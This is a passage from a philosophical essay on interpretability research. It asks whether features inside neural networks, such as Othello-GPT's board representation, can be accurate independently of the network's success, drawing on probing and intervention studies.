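Allowing only linear maps rules out the maps that worked on untrained models. This restriction has a basis in how networks are built. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later units can easily use information that lies along a direction. Harding's requirement that probes be plausible stand-ins for the later layers has a similar basis. But several layers together can extract information that no weighted sum reveals, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts in such ways. The reasoning therefore supports a looser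 rule, that a map shouldn't be able to extract more than the later layers actually do. Harding leaves open which probes meet that standard.

Sutter and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, linear maps scored higher roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful maps scored high throughout training. They see this as a reason to favour linear maps, but acknowledge that they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even they may supply some of the answer.

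Testing on new inputs has a better justification. When a map works with new names on the trained model but fails on the untrained one, the difference must have something to do with what the model learned in training, so the result is evidence about the network, regardless of how useful the map is. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way, as the even set does from the first. A new task, such as guessing the season from h, can also expose a wrong label. A test on new inputs still can't distinguish between maps that both pass, as the linear and non-linear maps did on the trained Pythia model.

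Another proposal requires both that the concept turns the feature on and that the feature changes the output. Geiger and colleagues already tie content to causes and effects in this way. The reason for requiring both is that a fact about the input can explain a correct answer only if it affects something that in turn affects the answer. For h, this requirement rules out "wolf" on the even set and keeps "snow".

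It doesn't rule out the direction between r and s, which changes with x and changes the output when patched. To exclude that, the variation that the input causes has to be the same variation that affects the output. In the small network we can check this by multiplying the weight into each unit by the weight out of it:

r: 1 × 0 = 0  
s: 0 × 2 = 0  
t: 1 × 1 = 1

Only t connects the input to the output. This relies on treating r, s and t as the real parts, and Wu and colleagues would object to that. A trained model is divided into components that compute separately, which gives some reason to prefer one set of parts, but less reason to prefer one set of directions within a component.

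Grant and colleagues' remedy also makes sense, because we want to explain what a network does on ordinary inputs. But we can't require the whole network to stay in a natural state, because an intervention sets h to a value that the photograph would not have caused. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the network must resemble a natural state, and how closely. A powerful map might also meet this requirement by always choosing the activations of some real input that happens to give the wanted answer.

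Finally, researchers can say how sure they are. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a swap score as an estimate of an average over stated populations of inputs and interventions, and works out how far off it could be. For a fixed number of random tests, n, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

To be 95% sure that an estimate is within five percentage points of the true value, a researcher needs 738 tests. To be within one point, she needs 18,445. Asiaee also gives versions of this guarantee that hold if she checks results as they come in and stops when she likes, or if she searches for failures and corrects for this. In his experiments, a method that exploits low variation between tests cut the number required by a factor of 10 to 30.

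These guarantees address a weakness, since researchers often report a single score from a few thousand swaps. But they take the simple model and its map as given. With 738 swaps from the first set, where the true score for "wolf" is 95%, a researcher could be 95% sure that her estimate was within five points of the true score. On the even set, she could be just as sure that the score was close to 50%. Asiaee notes that even changing how many variables each test swaps changes the claim. So somebody has to choose the populations, and the choice depends on what they want to explain. A pragmatist can agree with that, but once the researcher has chosen the even set, the score for "wolf" on it is about 50% whatever result she wants.

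### What an intervention adds to a probe

An intervention can show that a network ignores information that a probe finds, as with u₁ in the adding network and r in the copying network, but it doesn't show what a feature is accurate about. For h, the evidence about accuracy came from changing the photographs, and a probe on the even set would have provided much of it. A researcher with both kinds of evidence can say that snow turns h on, that h makes the network answer "wolf", and that the network therefore does well where snow and wolves appear together. Each of these claims could have turned out false, and she can check the first without knowing the network's score.

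That explanation still doesn't establish what h is *supposed* to activate for. If h also activates for white sand, changing the photograph will reveal it, and switching h off will change the answer just as it does for snow. But we can't tell from either experiment whether h is supposed to detect snow and made a mistake, or is supposed to detect pale patches and was correct.

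## Whether accuracy and success come apart in trained networks

Accuracy and success vary separately in the wolf and husky network, so "accurate" isn't just another word for "successful". But the network is an invented example, and we can't learn from it what training produces.

A trained network might do well although nothing in it represents what researchers expected to find. Rorty would welcome that, since he thinks something can be useful without being about anything, as a thumb is. A network might also give a wrong answer while one of its features is accurate. That would show that accuracy and success differ, but not that accuracy explains success. For example, the unit u₁ in the adding network was always accurate about the sum of the first two digits, but the network never used it. So a realist also needs cases in which a network fails because a feature is inaccurate, and in which somebody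 established the inaccuracy without relying on the failure.

These cases bear on Rorty's premise that we can't check accuracy apart from the success it is meant to explain. None of them would refute everything he held, since a follower could accept that a feature agrees with the facts and still deny that it is about them.

### A network that never sees the board

The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times during the game.

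In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it hadn't been trained on, its most probable move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with 6.71% for an untrained copy.

A network might almost always choose legal moves because it has memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its top move was still legal 99.98% of the time on games it couldn't have memorised. The result rules out memory for whole lists of moves, but they note that some test positions may have come up in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

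They trained their probes to predict the colour of each square from this network, from an untrained one and from one trained on about 112,000 championship games. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Training | Top move illegal | Squares misread, linear probe | Squares misread, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
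| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On a board of 64 squares, 1.7% is about one square and 9.4% is about six. This measure of accuracy doesn't depend on what the network predicts next, but accuracy and success rise together across the three networks. A realist would expect this if the network uses the board to find legal moves, and so would someone who thinks accuracy and success are the same thing.

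Goldstein and Levinstein worry that the probe works out the board from the moves. The nonlinear probe could have done the same with the untrained network, but it misread a quarter of the squares, though random weights may make the moves harder to recover. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues, which label discs by player instead of by colour, are stronger evidence because they read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. A disc's colour depends on which later moves trapped it, and a weighted sum of the moves can't determine that in general, so the network must have done most of the computation before the probe read the result.

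*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a general condition. A network has learned a model of something only if a function as simple as the probe could not have extracted the same information directly from the input. Othello-GPT's information about colour meets this condition, but its information about empty squares does not, because a square is occupied exactly when it appears in the input list of moves or is one of the four in the centre.

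To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with five legal moves, for example, they took the five most probable predictions and counted the legal moves missing from that list plus the illegal moves in it. Measured against the edited boards, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the change to its activations and 0.12 with the best version of the method. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the 1,000 edits produced no errors.

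Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training can't have rewarded any move on those boards, so past success with the whole position can't give the edited pattern its content. A teleosemanticist could reply, as with the bee's new dance, that training established a general way of matching activations to squares. That seems right, and it means a new pattern's content depends on past successes, but it doesn't make the pattern's accuracy the same as present success.

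### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT can't follow a game as people do, by updating the board after every move, because a game may last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) adds that the network can't build on the finished board from the previous move, because it completes that board too late for the layers that would use it.

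Lin and colleagues think the network relies on many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, if a player has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the features for B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". They also found 610 units that switch on almost exactly when the discs are in one of a few arrangements that make a particular move legal. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game. Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the network also learned a single compact procedure.

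This is mostly a claim about how the network works out the board, though people sometimes present it as evidence against a board model. The rule about A4 updates features for squares, and those features can be accurate even if the rules that update them are untidy. The board features also appear in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

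The untidy rules also provide a natural example of a feature being wrong. The rule about A4 sometimes applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and it pushes the features for those squares towards the wrong colour. They take longer to settle but reach the right colour in later layers. Li and colleagues saw something similar after one of their edits, when the next layer changed the edited square back.

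The later layers change these early features towards the real board. This supports reading the features as sometimes wrong, because Geiger and colleagues allowed us to prefer a reading that fits less well if the rest of the system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. Someone could still say that the early feature only means "a player has used A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied", and so was never wrong, but the later changes give us a better reason to say what a feature is *supposed* to indicate than anything we had for h. Lin and colleagues warn that they trained their probe on one layer and used it on the others, so probes trained separately for each layer might give different results.

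### Success without the expected feature

Predicting a game well doesn't require a model of it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, though nobody would say the table had a model of the game.

Othello-GPT may rely less on its representation of the board late in the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates this representation and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which they could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which they could read the legal moves. From about move 30, they could often read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board, even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right. As the board fills up, a larger share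 of the empty squares are legal, so the network may be able to use a shortcut that needs only part of the board.

A follower of Rorty could fairly say that accuracy about the whole board doesn't explain those predictions. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game, errors still fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, at least one of which still uses that representation.

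The network trained on championship games gives more reason for doubt. Two openings that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, leave the same legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and others found this network sometimes predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that reaches the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games does treat openings that reach the same board as equivalent.

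Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can make legal moves almost every time, and have a board state that can be read from it almost perfectly, while probably just memorising patterns in its training games. That seems too strong, because in Li and colleagues' tests the championship network's top move was illegal about one time in twenty, and its probe misread about six squares. A network with such an inaccurate board might well make mistakes in unfamiliar positions. The test by Vafa and others also measures only outputs, so it can't show whether the features were inaccurate or whether later layers used accurate ones badly.

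In a chess experiment, the content that a language model's "latent thoughts" were expected to carry seems to have made no difference to its performance. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained the model to suggest moves after a series of these thoughts, in which its own activations are fed back as input in place of written reasoning. Many researchers assume that such thoughts work like a scratchpad. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. The model did just as well when Kshirsagar replaced the thoughts with a single fixed list of numbers or with random noise of the same size. Removing the thoughts lowered performance slightly, and only replacing them with zeros made it collapse, to 9% legal moves after reinforcement learning and 1% before it.

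The improvement did not come from the thoughts representing the position more accurately. This supports Rorty's warning against inferring accuracy from success, though the evidence comes from one model and one independent researcher. Kshirsagar judged the replacements by the model's moves, which shows whether the model used the thoughts' content but not whether that content was accurate. The model may also represent the position somewhere else.

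### Right information and a wrong output

Correct information is easy to find in a network that fails. The untrained Othello network nearly always picks an illegal move, yet a probe can read three-quarters of the squares from it. This is partly because the activations preserve some information about the moves, and partly because always guessing "empty" already gets 53% of the squares right. Accuracy and success can therefore differ, but nobody would use the untrained network's accuracy about the board to explain anything.

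A trained network might have the right answer to a question and still give the wrong one. Burns and colleagues' consistency probe scored higher than the language models on the same questions, so it must have been right on some that the models got wrong. The answer key didn't come from the models, so this measure of accuracy didn't depend on their output.

A probe may compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, and a probe trained on 10,000 correct answers gets 80%. Perhaps the model had the extra answers and lost them in its later layers. But the probe may instead have learned from the 10,000 answers how to combine clues that the model never combines. We can't tell which happened from the scores alone. Burns and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training their probe without correct answers, but as we saw,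 such a probe might detect what most people would say. It would then be more accurate than the model without detecting a representation of truth.

Interventions can help here too, though a negative result may be hard to interpret. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used artificial pictures in 18 classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of outline. They knew the right description of every picture because they had generated it. Linear probes could read these properties from the networks' activations, and removing one property left the others readable. But removing a property didn't affect classification as it should have if the property played its expected causal role. Classification may not have depended on the property in the way the probes suggested, or the researchers may not have fully removed it, since they took out only the most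 prominent direction for each property.

Cao and colleagues come close to finding a case where Othello-GPT has the right information but gives a wrong output. Their linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto an occupied square from moves that trap no discs. They also tried a measure that needs no labels and uses how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, or about 75% with a sparse autoencoder, where chance is 50%. The rules of Othello determine which moves are illegal, so this check doesn't depend on the network's predictions.

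These are averages, but the argument requires evidence from particular cases that the activations represented a move as illegal on the same occasion that the network predicted it. Legality is also hard to probe for in a network trained to predict legal moves. A probe that seems to detect which moves are legal may instead be detecting what the network is about to predict, much as h could mean "the network is about to answer 'wolf'". Probes for the colour of a disc don't have this problem, because the network never has to output a colour.

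### Failures that begin with a feature

The Othello edits produce the kind of failure a realist needs. After an edit, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, and some of them are illegal in the real game. Researchers can tell that the edited feature is wrong about the real game by comparing the probe's reading with the moves played. They can also predict the network's mistakes from the rules of Othello and the position the feature now indicates. A follower of Rorty could describe all this as one set of numbers causing another, but would still need to work out which moves are legal on the edited board to predict an edit's effect without running the network.

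Researchers caused those failures. It is harder to show that the network's own mistakes begin the same way. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58. (This is consistent with Li and colleagues' 0.01%, which counts only the top move and averages over whole games.) Nanda and colleagues found that their probes also become less accurate late in the game. The network might be predicting illegal moves because it misreads squares, or a crowded board might make it harder both to read squares and to predict legal moves.

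A researcher could test this by taking positions where the network's top move is illegal and correcting only the squares that the probe misreads. If the top move then became legal, the misread squares would be a good explanation of the mistake. Setting h to match the animal was bound to repair the wolf classifier, because h alone determined its answer. Correcting the colour of a disc could fail to make the move legal, for instance if the move came from a shortcut that ignores that disc. Lin and colleagues suggest studying these mistakes, which they think may be rare cases that the local rules handle badly.

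In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) repaired mistakes that image classifiers make on their own. One of their test sets was Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading cue for some birds. They made a second version of each picture without the cue, ran the classifier on both, and copied activations from the second run into the first where the cue appeared. In early layers, this removed most of the cue's effect on the answer. A little over halfway through the network, it largely stopped working because the cue had already affected activations elsewhere. When Wang and Lu say that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", they mean removed from one place inside the network, not from the picture.

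Wang and Lu then trained a small additional network to predict what the activations at that place would have been without the cue, and to choose the layer at which to replace them. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, while average accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 96.3%. On UrbanCars, which has two misleading cues, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. Part of the training used the correct labels, but leaving that part out lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over both datasets, only from 85.6% to 84.9%. This suggests that the additional network had not simply learned to recognise birds and cars.

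Whether these repairs corrected a misrepresentation depends on what the activations represent. Suppose a waterbird is pasted onto a picture of a forest. If the activations for the background represent land, they are accurate, because there is land in the picture. The mistake comes later, when the classifier treats land as a sign of a landbird. Replacing those activations then improves the answers but makes the activations less accurate about the background. If the activations instead represent the kind of bird, the replacement removes an error. We faced the same choice between "snow" and "wolf" in an invented example, but these networks are real.

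Wang and Lu measured the cue's influence by the change in the classifier's output, so we can't tell from their results which reading is right. A probe could help, since whoever assembled the pictures knows the bird and the background in each. The useful pictures are those where the two don't match. If the activations for those pictures varied with the background and not with the bird, the repairs would have raised the network's success by making it less accurate about something it had got right.
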